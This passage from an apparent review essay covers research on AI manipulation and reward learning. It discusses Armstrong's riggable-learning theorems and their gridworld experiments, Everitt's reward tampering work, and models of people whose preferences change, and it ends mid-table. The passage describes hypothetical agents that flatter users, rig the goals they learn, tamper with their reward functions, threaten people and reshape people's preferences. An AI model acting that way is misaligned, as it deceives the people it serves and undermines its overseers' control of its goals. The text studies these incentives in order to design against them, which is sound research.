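An older objection applies even if researchers settle on a definition and designers use it to penalise manipulation. If designers ban something that an AI has reason to do, the AI will often choose the closest thing they didn't ban. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the substitute may be just as dangerous.

In Ruth's case, let *R* be the chance that a message leads to a booking, and let *D* be 1 if the message meets the definition of manipulation and 0 if it doesn't. The assistant chooses the message with the highest value of *R* − *kD*, where *k* is the size of the penalty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *R* is 0.90 for flattery and 0.50 for the plain statistic. If *k* is 0.6, flattery scores 0.30 and the statistic scores 0.50, so the assistant prefers the statistic. But the assistant can also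 write, "Most people who read this far book the same day, because they care about their families." Suppose the definition doesn't cover this message because it contains no compliment. Its *D* is then 0 and its *R* is 0.85, so it scores highest and the assistant sends it.

Raising *k* to a million changes nothing, because the penalty never applies to that message. Designers can widen the definition to cover it, but the assistant will then look for another message that the definition misses. As designers keep widening the definition, they begin to penalise the statistic and the coaching as well.

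The objection applies only if the AI searches for what scores well, its objective differs from what people really want, and there are too many options for anyone to check. A programmer can ban an AI from playing the centre square in noughts and crosses and be sure the ban works, because there are only nine squares and only one is the centre. But nobody can check every sentence that might get Ruth to book.

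The objection applies to learned concepts too. If *D* comes from a frozen classifier, the assistant will find manipulative messages that the classifier wrongly passes, as long as it gains by finding them and searches hard enough. So the objection counts against any attempt to leave an AI with a reason to manipulate people and then prohibit manipulation, whether the prohibition relies on a definition or on learned examples. Experiments are needed to measure how quickly a real system finds such gaps.

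One response is to list what the AI may do instead of what it may not. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests that AI systems shouldn't try to influence people's beliefs except in permitted ways that depend on the situation. For instance, an AI could answer a question without considering what the person will do with the answer. When arguing for a point, it would do so openly, with arguments the person can follow. Designers would then need to define some forms of counsel, perhaps narrowly, but could leave manipulation undefined. The AI would be less helpful, since much good advice would fall outside the list. It could also misuse the permitted forms of influence, for example by choosing which true facts to mention.

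### What researchers would do first

Someone who accepts all this and still thinks definitions are useful would probably start by asking what each definition is for. A broad one like Kenton and colleagues' can be used to alert a human reviewer, who can dismiss false alarms. A definition used in training has to classify Ruth's coaching correctly, because the AI will stop doing whatever training penalises.

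They would then write pairs of cases that differ in one respect. In one pair, Ruth asks for coaching either on her own initiative or after the assistant gives her the idea. In another, the traveller hears about three real crashes, with or without the number of flights that landed safely. These pairs show which features affect whether a definition applies, and they would be useful even to researchers who plan to train a classifier. Researchers should measure whether people agree on how to judge the cases before building on those judgments.

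Deception would come next, since it already has a definition that requires neither intent nor free will. Researchers could try to state that definition precisely enough for a program to apply, first in settings where they know what the listener believes. For consent, they would start by listing influences that need no permission, so that the definition is not circular. Changes in people's values would come last, because the existing proposals all depend on weights that nobody knows how to choose.

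At each stage they would give the definition to an AI with a strong reason to get around it, and have people examine what it found. If every repair led to another near miss that people plainly recognised as manipulation, Byrnes's guess would seem more likely to be right. If the near misses became rarer, or people couldn't agree on whether they were manipulation, the definition might be good enough to use.

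## Theorems on reward learning that the agent cannot steer

Designers who can't define manipulation could try to make it pointless. If nothing an agent does can change the goal it ends up with, it gains nothing by manipulating people to change that goal, and designers don't have to distinguish its advice from manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues worked out the conditions under which a learning process has this property, and proved what can go wrong without it.

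### A rule from histories to goals

In their model, an agent acts and observes for a fixed number of turns. The record of everything it did and saw is its history, and a reward function gives each complete history a number. A learning process is a rule that takes a complete history *h* and returns a probability, P(*R* | *h*), for each candidate reward function *R*. The agent picks the policy (its plan for what to do in every situation) that has the highest expected value. To get that value, add up the following over all histories and all candidate reward functions:

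P(*h* | policy) × P(*R* | *h*) × *R*(*h*)

The agent scores its whole history by the goal it holds at the end. It can get a high score by earning more reward under a given goal, or by ending with a goal that makes reward easy to earn.

This definition of learning is deliberately broad. *Learning and manipulating learning*, Stuart Armstrong's introduction to the paper, gives the example of a coin that someone has tossed and left on a rock. The agent will look at the coin in an hour and adopt one goal if it shows heads and another if it shows tails. The agent starts with 50–50 odds on heads and tails and updates on what it sees, as learners usually do. But if it can also turn the coin over, it can choose its own goal.

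An uninfluenceable process rules this out. Some rule must assign a goal, or a probability for each goal, to every environment *μ* that the agent might be in, so that

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | *μ*) × P(*μ* | *h*),

where the sum runs over the possible environments. The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. The agent can investigate more or less thoroughly, but investigating doesn't change what there is to find.

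Unriggability is a weaker property. A learning process is unriggable if, from any point in the history, every policy gives the same probability-weighted average of the reward functions the agent might end up with. The agent may be able to make its goal more or less certain, but it can't expect to push it in a chosen direction.

### The child who picks a parent

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who will become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier, so the child gets a reward of 10 if banking turns out to be the goal and 1 if medicine does. Whether the child can steer the outcome depends on what the child believes about the parents.

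| What the child believes | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

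If the parents agree, asking either of them only reveals which of two worlds the child lives in. If the child is certain they disagree, choosing which parent to ask amounts to choosing a career.

In the case of independent answers, neither parent is more likely to say banker, so the child can't change the expected result by choosing whom to ask. But suppose the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. The child would become certain of banking after asking the mother, or of medicine after asking the father. The child's choice therefore settles part of the answer, because no fact about that world could make both careers the right one.

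The child follows the same rule in all three cases, and only its beliefs differ. This complicates design because an agent's beliefs change whenever it learns something. In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, the child with independent parents finds one parent's diary. Suppose this raises the chance that the mother will answer banker from 50% to 60% (an invented figure). Asking her is now worth 6.4 and asking the father is still worth 5.5, so true information has made the process riggable. If the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand, the diary would have changed the child's expectations of both equally.

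Careful enquiry doesn't guarantee a sound process either. Armstrong's introduction uses the old puzzle of two guards, one who lies and one who tells the truth. An AI has to find out from them whether people prefer cake or death. It could work out which guard is truthful and, once it is sure, ask him and adopt his answer. Suppose it is nearly sure which guard is truthful and expects him to say cake, but death would be easier to provide. It then does best by never finishing its enquiry, or by taking control of the guard and making him say death. If it instead asks a random guard straight away and adopts the answer, it can't steer the result, so the process counts as proper learning, even though it gives people the opposite of what they want half the time.

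### Why the two properties are close

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. If the environment fixes the goal, the average goal depends only on how likely each environment is, and the agent can't expect its own investigations to shift those odds in a chosen direction.

The converse fails in a chess example. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it may press a button that makes the reward depend on its side losing instead. Pressing the button leaves the average goal unchanged, since the agent is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. The agent presses the button anyway, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

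Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they construct an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a different set of environments, that gives the agent the same chance of each observation and the same average goal after each complete history, so the agent's best behaviour is also the same. In a later post, Armstrong explains this with a ghost that has decided on the child's career and speaks through whichever parent the child asks. The child hears each answer as often as before, but the goal now depends on a single fact, the ghost's opinion.

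Without a ghost, the goals have to be stranger. In the world where both parents say banker, the child's goal must be one and a half times the banking goal minus half the medical one, which comes to 14.5. Where both say doctor, the weights swap, giving −3.5. Where they disagree, the goal is an even mixture of the two, which comes to 5.5. A child who hears "banker" can't tell whether the parents agree, so the expected value is the average of 14.5 and 5.5, which is 10, as before.

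This equivalence also preserves bad behaviour. In a world where a ghost wants white to win the chess game, the ghost could fix the toss after seeing whether the agent pressed the button. If the agent pressed it, the ghost makes the agent play black, and the agent loses on purpose so that white wins. Losing on purpose is the right thing to do in that world, and the agent's learning is uninfluenceable. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an unriggable agent will behave well in the world it is actually in.

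### Losing under every possible goal

A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every goal. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, and that the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whatever the goal is. Asking the mother gives 9 points under the banking goal and 0 under the medical goal, while asking the father gives 10 and 1. Asking the father is better under both goals. But the child asks the mother, because asking her leads to the banking goal and 9 points, while asking the father leads to the medical goal and 1 point.

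Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable learning process never does this. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the agent's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. Relabelling replaces the reward functions with others in a way that preserves weighted averages, and keeps the structure of the process.

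The proof constructs the bad case. If a process is riggable, then at some point two actions, left and right, lead to different average goals. The new rewards can be chosen so that the goal reached by going left gives 1 for left and 2 for right, and the goal reached by going right gives −1 for left and 0 for right. Going right earns one point more under both goals. But the agent is scored by the goal its action leads to, so it goes left and gets 1, because going right would get it 0.

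The theorem guarantees that such a relabelling exists, but the designers' actual goals need not resemble it. When asking carries no penalty, a child who rigs the answer by asking the mother sacrifices nothing in this sense. So a riggable process has no general protection against self-defeating behaviour, but the theorem does not determine how much any particular system would lose.

### Three bad habits in a small grid

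Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents in a grid of 4 by 3 squares. Money lies directly north of the agent's starting square, a stethoscope directly south, the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The money is worth 10 under the banking goal, the stethoscope 1 under the medical goal, and every turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward. They trained each agent 1,000 times with Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the value of actions from experience.

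The standard agent treats the two goals as equally likely until it hears its first answer, which it then adopts. The counterfactual agent's goal is whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. The researchers calculated each agent's true reward from the mother's answer, which they treated as correct.

| What the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Its nominal reward | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
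|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor (known) | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor (known) | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and unknown | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same as each other, but unknown | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", both agents can predict her answer. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent first walks to the mother and back, because it can't count banking as its goal until it has heard her say so. Asking this pointless question lowers its reward by 0.4.

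When both parents are certain to say doctor, the standard agent avoids them. If it asks, its best score is 0.7, from visiting the father and then fetching the stethoscope. If it never asks, it counts half the value of the money as reward and scores 4.9. Its true goal was medicine, so it actually earns no reward and takes a penalty for one turn.

When the parents' answers are independent, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. Half the time the parents agree, and the agent earns 5.2 on average. The other half, it follows the wrong instruction and gets −0.3, so its overall average is 2.45.

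These agents steer what they learn by choosing whom to ask and whether to ask. They don't deceive anybody, so a filter that checked their messages for manipulation would find nothing wrong. The experiment confirms that ordinary training can find such strategies, but the researchers built the grid to display them, so it doesn't show how often they would appear in a large system. The true rewards also depend on the researchers' decision to treat the mother's answer as the correct one. If they had chosen the father's answer, the agent that asked him would have been right.

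### The reward that would have been written

The counterfactual agent illustrates a general repair. Suppose designers tell an agent to maximise the reward somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago. If it obeys properly, its learning is uninfluenceable. If they tell it to maximise the reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the reward itself. But they could tell it to maximise the reward the envelope would have contained in an hour if they had not turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but that gives it no information about what the envelope would have contained otherwise.

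To apply this to any learning process, designers choose a default policy. For each possible environment, they work out which histories the default policy would produce and which goals the original process would have learned from those histories. The resulting probabilities become the agent's goal in that environment. Since the default policy is fixed, the agent's actual actions can't affect these probabilities.

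In the mailbox example, suppose the default policy is to ask plainly whether to delete 4,000 messages. The goal is then to delete them only if the owner would have agreed to that question. The assistant therefore gains nothing by asking vaguely about tidying up, even though nobody has told it that vagueness is manipulative. But truthfully warning the owner that new mail will soon bounce can't change the goal either. In the earlier figures, 40% of owners agree to the plain question and 70% agree after the warning. If the warning never turns a yes into a no, 30 of every 100 owners would want the deletion once they knew the facts but won't get it.

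Designers could add the warning to the default policy because they consider it counsel, but then they are still drawing part of the line between counsel and manipulation when they choose the default. This is more manageable because they have to judge only one script for one task and don't need a definition that covers every possible message. They can't avoid the judgement by using the null policy, because then nobody asks the owner anything and there may be no answer to learn from.

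Armstrong and colleagues also describe a purely algebraic fix, which adjusts the learned reward function after each action to cancel any steering by the agent. This makes the learning process unriggable, but it can leave the agent with the same kind of odd goal as before, 1.5 times one reward function minus 0.5 times another.

### Passwords, rocks and diamonds

Designers may not notice that they have given an agent a way to steer. According to *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, the forum bot's learning process is uninfluenceable if the bot can only send a fixed request for the password. Once it can send any message, it can tell users the password, so the process becomes riggable even though the goal and the check haven't changed. A commenter objected that knowing a password is a poor proxy for having permission. That's true, but a better proxy would also need a check, and the bot could rig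 that too if its messages affected what was being checked.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues used causal diagrams to study this kind of path in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In their example, an agent in a grid should bring diamonds to a goal area. Its reward function wrongly favours rocks, but a user will correct it if the agent walks past. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. Each agent design leads to different behaviour.

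| What the agent optimises | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|
| Whatever reward it will receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Its current reward function, allowing for the effect of later corrections on its own behaviour | Avoids the user and leaves the tiles alone |
| Its current reward function, planning as if no correction will ever come | Neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles |
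| The goal the user intended, with the user's input as evidence | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| The reward function that a fixed, safe policy would have led to | Predicts the user's correction and collects diamonds |

Everitt and colleagues say an agent tampers if it influences the reward function by breaking a condition that users rely on when they hope the reward function will come to match what they intended. In the grid, the conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user or step on the tiles. Researchers would have to write new conditions for every system. They need the conditions to describe what went wrong, but the designs don't use them. An agent that plans as if no correction will come has no reason to influence its reward function by any means, legitimate or not.

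The problem of the nearest unblocked strategy therefore doesn't arise here. Ruth's assistant still gained from manipulating her, so it looked for messages that the definition of manipulation had missed. An agent that gains nothing by changing its goal has no reason to look for such gaps, however capable it becomes. This is the strongest argument for working on incentives before definitions. Everitt and colleagues describe their designs as robust to arbitrary increases in capability.

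Their proofs assume, among other things, that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. If other parties can read it, the agent may have reason to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The diagrams can prove that an incentive is absent, but a path in a diagram shows only that one is possible. *The Veto Variable (2026)* describes this literature as showing that an agent has a formally derived incentive to modify the people who enforce its goal if they stand in its way, which a diagram alone can't establish.

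The design that ignores later corrections is related to the indifference methods for making agents safe to interrupt. Another drawback of this design is that the agent cares only about its current goal, so it may get itself into a position where it can't achieve the goal it receives next. It also won't go out of its way to be corrected. The agent that treats the user's input as evidence does seek correction, which makes it more attractive if designers can build it.

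### Learning from answers that may be wrong

To treat an answer as evidence, the agent needs to know how likely people are to give that answer under each goal they might have. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent can't learn these probabilities from its own data, because it never observes the person's real goal. The designers therefore have to supply them.

In the mailbox example, again with invented numbers, suppose 40 of every 100 owners want the old messages deleted, and exactly those 40 say yes to the plain question. All 40 also say yes to the vague question, but so do 55 owners who don't want the deletion. If the designers have modelled this correctly, the agent treats a yes to the vague question as a 40/95, or 42%, chance that the owner wants the messages deleted. If a wanted deletion is worth 1 and an unwanted one is worth −1, the agent does better to leave the messages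 alone even after that yes, so the vague question is worth nothing to it. The plain question is worth 0.4, and the agent asks it because it learns more from the answer.

If the designers assumed that only willing owners say yes, the agent takes a vague yes to mean that the owner is willing and deletes the tax correspondence. It believes a false yes, though it wasn't trying to get one. The usual formula for how people choose doesn't cover answers that the agent has tampered with.

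Designers who take this approach don't need a definition of manipulation, but they do need a good model of how people answer under different kinds of influence. Such a model is a more promising subject for experiments than a definition, because researchers can measure how wording changes answers. Researchers have already improved reward inference by learning how people fall short of rational choice, but the methods that *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent (2026)* reviews assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same. The true warning about bouncing mail is hard to fit into such a model, since designers must decide whether an owner who then agrees wanted the deletion all along. If the owner's preferences really changed, there is no single fixed goal for the agent to discover.

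### Manipulation that the theorems leave alone

An agent that can't steer what it learns may still try to learn it quickly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences. The answers may be accurate and the learning process uninfluenceable, but the user has not consented to the interrogation.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition (2026)* studies a gentler form of this influence, in which robots choose actions that lead a person into situations where the person's behaviour reveals more about their goal. A colleague might welcome this because it helps the robot help them, but an opponent presumably would not. Uninfluenceability doesn't distinguish these cases, because in both the robot is only learning about the person's goal.

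A comment under Armstrong's introduction raises a more serious problem. Suppose an agent is rewarded for how much its human teacher smiles, and nothing the agent does can change that reward function. Its learning process is unriggable because it always arrives at the same goal, but the agent still has a strong reason to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. The commenter concludes that this mathematical approach is probably a dead end unless researchers add constraints that separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment, as some of Everitt and colleagues' diagrams do.

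The commenter is right about the scope of the theorems, but "dead end" seems too harsh. The theorems concern how an agent gets its goal, and smiling is a bad goal. Still, they leave out much of what people mean by manipulation. Ruth's health assistant earned a point for every booking. That goal never changed, so its learning was trivially uninfluenceable, but it could still earn more points by flattering her. Uninfluenceable learning removes one motive for manipulating the people who teach an agent its goal. It doesn't protect everyone else whose behaviour affects the agent's reward, or even the teachers if the goal depends on how they feel.

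### What designers must settle in advance

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers must work out a great deal rigorously beforehand. This supports one part of the definition-first argument, that before learning starts there must be something the agent can't influence. Designers must fix whose answers count, to which question and under what conditions, but they can specify all of that without saying what manipulation is.

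An agent's goal can change even if its learning process is fixed. For example, the agent can learn from the conclusions of an isolated panel of judges as they arrive, because those conclusions are facts outside its control. Everitt and colleagues also suggest a way for designers to replace the learning process. The agent would learn in an uninfluenceable way but plan as if nobody will ever change the process, so it would have no reason to resist a change. This partly answers the concession, although neither group tested the combination on a large system.

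If a process consists of asking a parent, the designers also have to define "asking" and "parent", which Armstrong and colleagues say is far beyond the scope of their paper. Loose definitions give the agent back the choice that the theorems were supposed to remove. If a step-parent also counts as a parent, the child can ask whichever parent will say "banker". If a leading question counts as asking, the mailbox assistant can go back to offering to tidy up.

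Armstrong's wider programme leaves the same kind of work to people. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI does most of the inferring, but people must first build in the correct assumptions and definitions. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) covers his later work on extending an AI's concepts sensibly to unfamiliar cases, such as a new combination of sausage and bread that may or may not be a hot dog. A learned concept of "asking", frozen before the agent starts, might be good enough. "Asking" is probably easier to pin down than "manipulating", because people can usually agree on whether someone put a plain question to the right person.

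The most immediate use of these results for researchers is checking designs. Auditors can't tell from an agent's final reward function whether the process that produced it was riggable, so they need to see the learning process. They can trace every path from the agent's actions to what it learns and ask what happens when a limited path allows more actions, as it did when the forum bot went from one message to any message.

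Armstrong and colleagues propose a harder project for future work, which is to find processes that are almost unriggable but that people can still adjust while they run. Researchers could measure how far an agent can push its expected goal and how much it gains by doing so. In the version with the diary, the child can shift the chance of banking by 10 percentage points and gains 0.9 by asking the mother. It would therefore accept a penalty of up to 0.9 to ask her. Whether a gap of that size is tolerable depends on what the agent could do to people for the same penalty, and finding out would take experiments with systems that talk to real people.

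## Theorems for people whose preferences are unclear or change

An agent that can't steer what it learns may still learn the wrong thing. It has to infer what people want from what they do, and people often act against their own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing people, however closely, isn't enough to infer what they want.

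### Four explanations of one smoker

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner turns what the person wants into actions, and it includes their biases, habits and mistakes. The person's policy is then π = *p*(*R*). An observer sees only π and has to infer *R* from it.

Suppose Ruth smokes every evening, and waits for cars to pass before she crosses the road. At least four planner-reward pairs predict this. (The rewards are invented.)

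| How Ruth chooses | Smoking | Not smoking | Waiting | Stepping out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She always picks the best option | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| She picks the best option unless she has a craving | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| She always picks the worst option | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| She follows fixed habits, whatever she wants | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An assistant that believed the explanation in the top row would buy Ruth cigarettes. If it believed the craving explanation, it would help her quit. If it believed she always picked the worst option, it would help her quit and also push her into traffic. Most people would choose the craving explanation, but Ruth behaves the same way under all four, so her behavior can't rule any of them out.

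More data won't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what Ruth would do in every possible situation. Asking her doesn't help by itself either, because her answer is another action. A woman who always picks the option she wants least would tell the assistant that she wants to live when she doesn't.

The short proof is that, for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann then apply an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever the agent does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the agent's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

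### Why the simplest explanation isn't good enough

When rival theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function.

Any such program must contain enough information to generate Ruth's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a program that only generates the behaviour. The fixed-habits explanation needs little more than that program and an instruction to ignore rewards, while the explanation in the top row needs the program and an instruction to give 1 point for whatever Ruth does. Both are therefore among the shortest explanations available, but neither helps us work out what she wants.

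Reversing a sensible explanation produces an even worse one. If we put minus signs in front of both the rewards and the planner in the craving explanation, they cancel and the prediction is unchanged, but under the new explanation Ruth wants to smoke and to be hit by a car. The new program is only a few symbols longer, so simplicity can't reliably distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

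Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the useless ones, because it has to include the size of every bias in every situation, such as how much more an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine. Even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, simplicity wouldn't be enough to pick it out, because the reversed explanation would be almost as short. It might be the shortest, since wants and weaknesses really did produce Ruth's behaviour, and a program that describes them might be the shortest way to generate it, much as the laws of physics may be the shortest description of events.

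### Where the missing assumption could come from

People judge one another's preferences every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as roughly rational. Nobody can deduce these assumptions from behaviour alone.

The usual reward-learning formula for comparing clips already assumes that people choose the better option more often than the worse one. This assumption rules out the idea that Ruth always picks the worst option, but it also means that her smoking counts as evidence that she likes to smoke. The formula works well for tasks that people do well, but poorly when their choices reflect their weaknesses.

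Designers can also try to train people to choose the way an algorithm assumes they do, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* proposes. In planner-reward terms, the training fixes the planner so that the algorithm can infer the rewards. The paper compares three assumptions about how people choose, including that they compare the total reward in each clip and that they compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Training is practical for paid raters who judge clips, but much less attractive for Ruth, because an assistant that taught her to choose differently would be influencing the decisions it was supposed to learn from.

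Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at the person's internal reasoning instead. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only four tens would beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls, either because she wants his money or because she wants to flatter him by letting him win. Her reasoning would show which. She wants the money if she calls because she judges from the cards that she has more than a 50% chance of winning, and she wants to flatter Bob if she calls because she judges from his confidence that her chance is less than 50%.

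This helps only if the observer knows which part of Alice's reasoning represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner. Labelling those parts correctly also requires an assumption, though perhaps neuroscience could test it.

### When an agent overrides someone's preferences

An appendix to the same paper applies the model to manipulation. The agent can leave Ruth alone or change her behaviour completely so that she acts to maximise a new reward function. Suppose it makes her spend her life collecting bottle tops. One explanation is that she is still rational and now really wants bottle tops. Another is that her wants haven't changed and the agent is making her act against them.

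Armstrong and Mindermann say that an action overrides a person's reward function *R* if it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret, meaning that they get much less, measured by *R*, than they could have. An informative advertisement leads Ruth to buy things she values, while a manipulative one leads her to buy things she doesn't.

This formally defines illegitimate influence, as the definition-first view requires, but the definition works only after somebody has supplied *R* and *p*. If the observer accepts that Ruth now wants bottle tops, her regret is zero and the agent counts as having done nothing wrong, just as the climbing video doesn't count as manipulative if we assume people never err.

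The definition also gives odd results. It has no natural baseline, so an agent counts as overriding Ruth's preferences if it merely fails to make her perfectly rational. But forced brain surgery that made her perfectly good at getting what she wants wouldn't count, because it would leave her with no regret. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model doesn't yet include mental integrity or self-determination; it doesn't include consent either.

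An agent may still override someone's preferences when it thinks the new ones are probably not what the person really wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving Ruth alone is worth 10 by her present preferences, while a life of bottle tops is worth 5 by those preferences and 1,000 by the new ones. If the agent gives the new preferences a 1% chance of being what she really wanted, it values the change at 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5, or 14.95, so it makes the change although it is 99% sure that this is bad for her. The agent can also choose which new preferences to give her, so it will look for ones that are very easy to satisfy.

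### When behaviour tells an observer nothing

*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) considers several people who each have an AI assistant. An assistant may gain by manipulating another assistant's user, because this changes what the other assistant learns.

Ward's forum post of the same title (2022) includes a theorem about an extreme case. Suppose a manipulator can make a target behave in any way, and the manipulator's choice doesn't depend on what the target wants. Then the target's behaviour carries no information about its reward function. The proof is that the observer would have seen exactly the same behaviour if the target had wanted something else.

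If the choice does depend on the target, some information remains. For example, it may be easier to push certain people into certain behaviour, and an observer who knows this can learn from which people were pushed into which behaviour. Ward is only partly right that the problem arises even without manipulation, as long as the observer can't tell whether any took place. Suppose Ruth is equally likely to want a scan or not, and there is a 10% chance that someone is controlling her answer and picking it by coin toss. Otherwise she answers truthfully. If she says yes, there is still a 95% chance that she wants the scan. Behaviour becomes uninformative only when manipulation is nearly certain, or when the observer has no idea how likely it is.

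The theorem matters for any plan to learn what manipulation is from people's judgements. If an agent could control those judgements completely, it would learn nothing by collecting more of them.

### Assuming that people want similar things

Ward and colleagues propose giving each assistant a shared-value prior, an assumption that everyone's reward functions are similar. Another user's behaviour then helps an assistant learn about its own user, so the assistant has a reason to let the other user act freely.

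In their example, two people each have an assistant that makes vaccines. An assistant can make 90 doses of one type or 50 of each. A person who gives weight *θ* to type 1 and 1 − *θ* to type 2 values 90 doses of type 1 at 90*θ* and 50 of each at 50. Making only type 1 is therefore best if *θ* is above 5/9, making only type 2 is best if *θ* is below 4/9, and making 50 of each is best in between.

Each person only states which type they prefer. One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines, and the other person's best response is to give in rather than answer truthfully. Suppose this assistant assumes the two people's values of *θ* differ by less than 1/18. If one prefers type 1 and the other type 2, their values must lie on either side of 1/2, and both must be between 4/9 and 5/9. The assistant then knows that 50 of each type is best for its own user. It could learn this only from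 the other person's honest answer, so it no longer gains by making the threat.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that this is at best a temporary solution, because once the assistant has learned all it can about its user, the other person's honest answers are no longer useful to it and it can start manipulating that person. He was also wary of building in an assumption that may be false. Ward agreed with both points and wasn't sure he endorsed the assumption himself, but he thought this was the right type of solution because it encourages cooperation during training.

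Shah's objection seems decisive against relying on the assumption alone. The assumption works in the vaccine example because the assistant happens to lack one piece of information that only the other person can give. Ward suggested keeping the assistant uncertain for longer, perhaps by modelling people's preferences as changing over time. The assistant would then have a continuing reason to pay attention, but designers would have to decide which of a person's changing preferences it should serve.

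### A later self who approves

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues, addresses that decision. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The dynamic-reward version adds the person's state of mind, *θ*, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change *θ* as well as the outside world. Each *θ* has its own reward function, *R*<sub>θ</sub>, which can evaluate any action, including those taken when the person was in a different state of mind.

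In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially gives 10 points to each turn in which it does nothing and −100 to each turn in which it shows him the theories. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 points to each turn in which he sees more and −100 to each turn in which he sees none. The totals over three turns depend on whether they are scored by Bob's initial preferences or by his preferences as a conspiracy theorist.

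| Which Bob scores each turn | AI does nothing | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is during that turn | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

Bob ends up sincerely glad that the AI changed him. No policy is best by Bob's standards both before and after the change, which Carroll, Foote and colleagues call normatively ambiguous.

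If designers score each turn by the Bob who lives through it and add up the scores, they need some way to compare how strongly the two Bobs feel, and the feedback doesn't provide one. Someone might defend this method by saying that the numbers are wrong, and that Bob should give the first turn −1,000,000 if he really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist. Carroll, Foote and colleagues reply that the later Bob could then exaggerate too, and neither would have a reason to stop.

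A second story shows why a better formula can't easily fix this. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once she has exercised, she is energetic and wants the nudges, even for the times when she is tired. Her numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule that uses only the numbers can do both.

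The argument does depend on leaving something out of the model. Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept that a critic could call the model incomplete and insist that its rewards should include everything relevant, but they doubt that designers could do this in practice.

### Eight ways to choose whose evaluation counts

They compare eight rules for what the AI should maximise, testing them on two more people besides Bob. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his AI can push him into becoming one, but he would hate the life once he had it. The other person reads news online, enjoys clickbait at first and then loses trust in what the system recommends. The table lists what each rule leads the AI to do.

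| Rule | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Shows news until the last turn |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him until the last turn | Shows news |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Shows clickbait |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become under the null policy | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Shows clickbait |
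| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they change | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next turn only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Shows clickbait |
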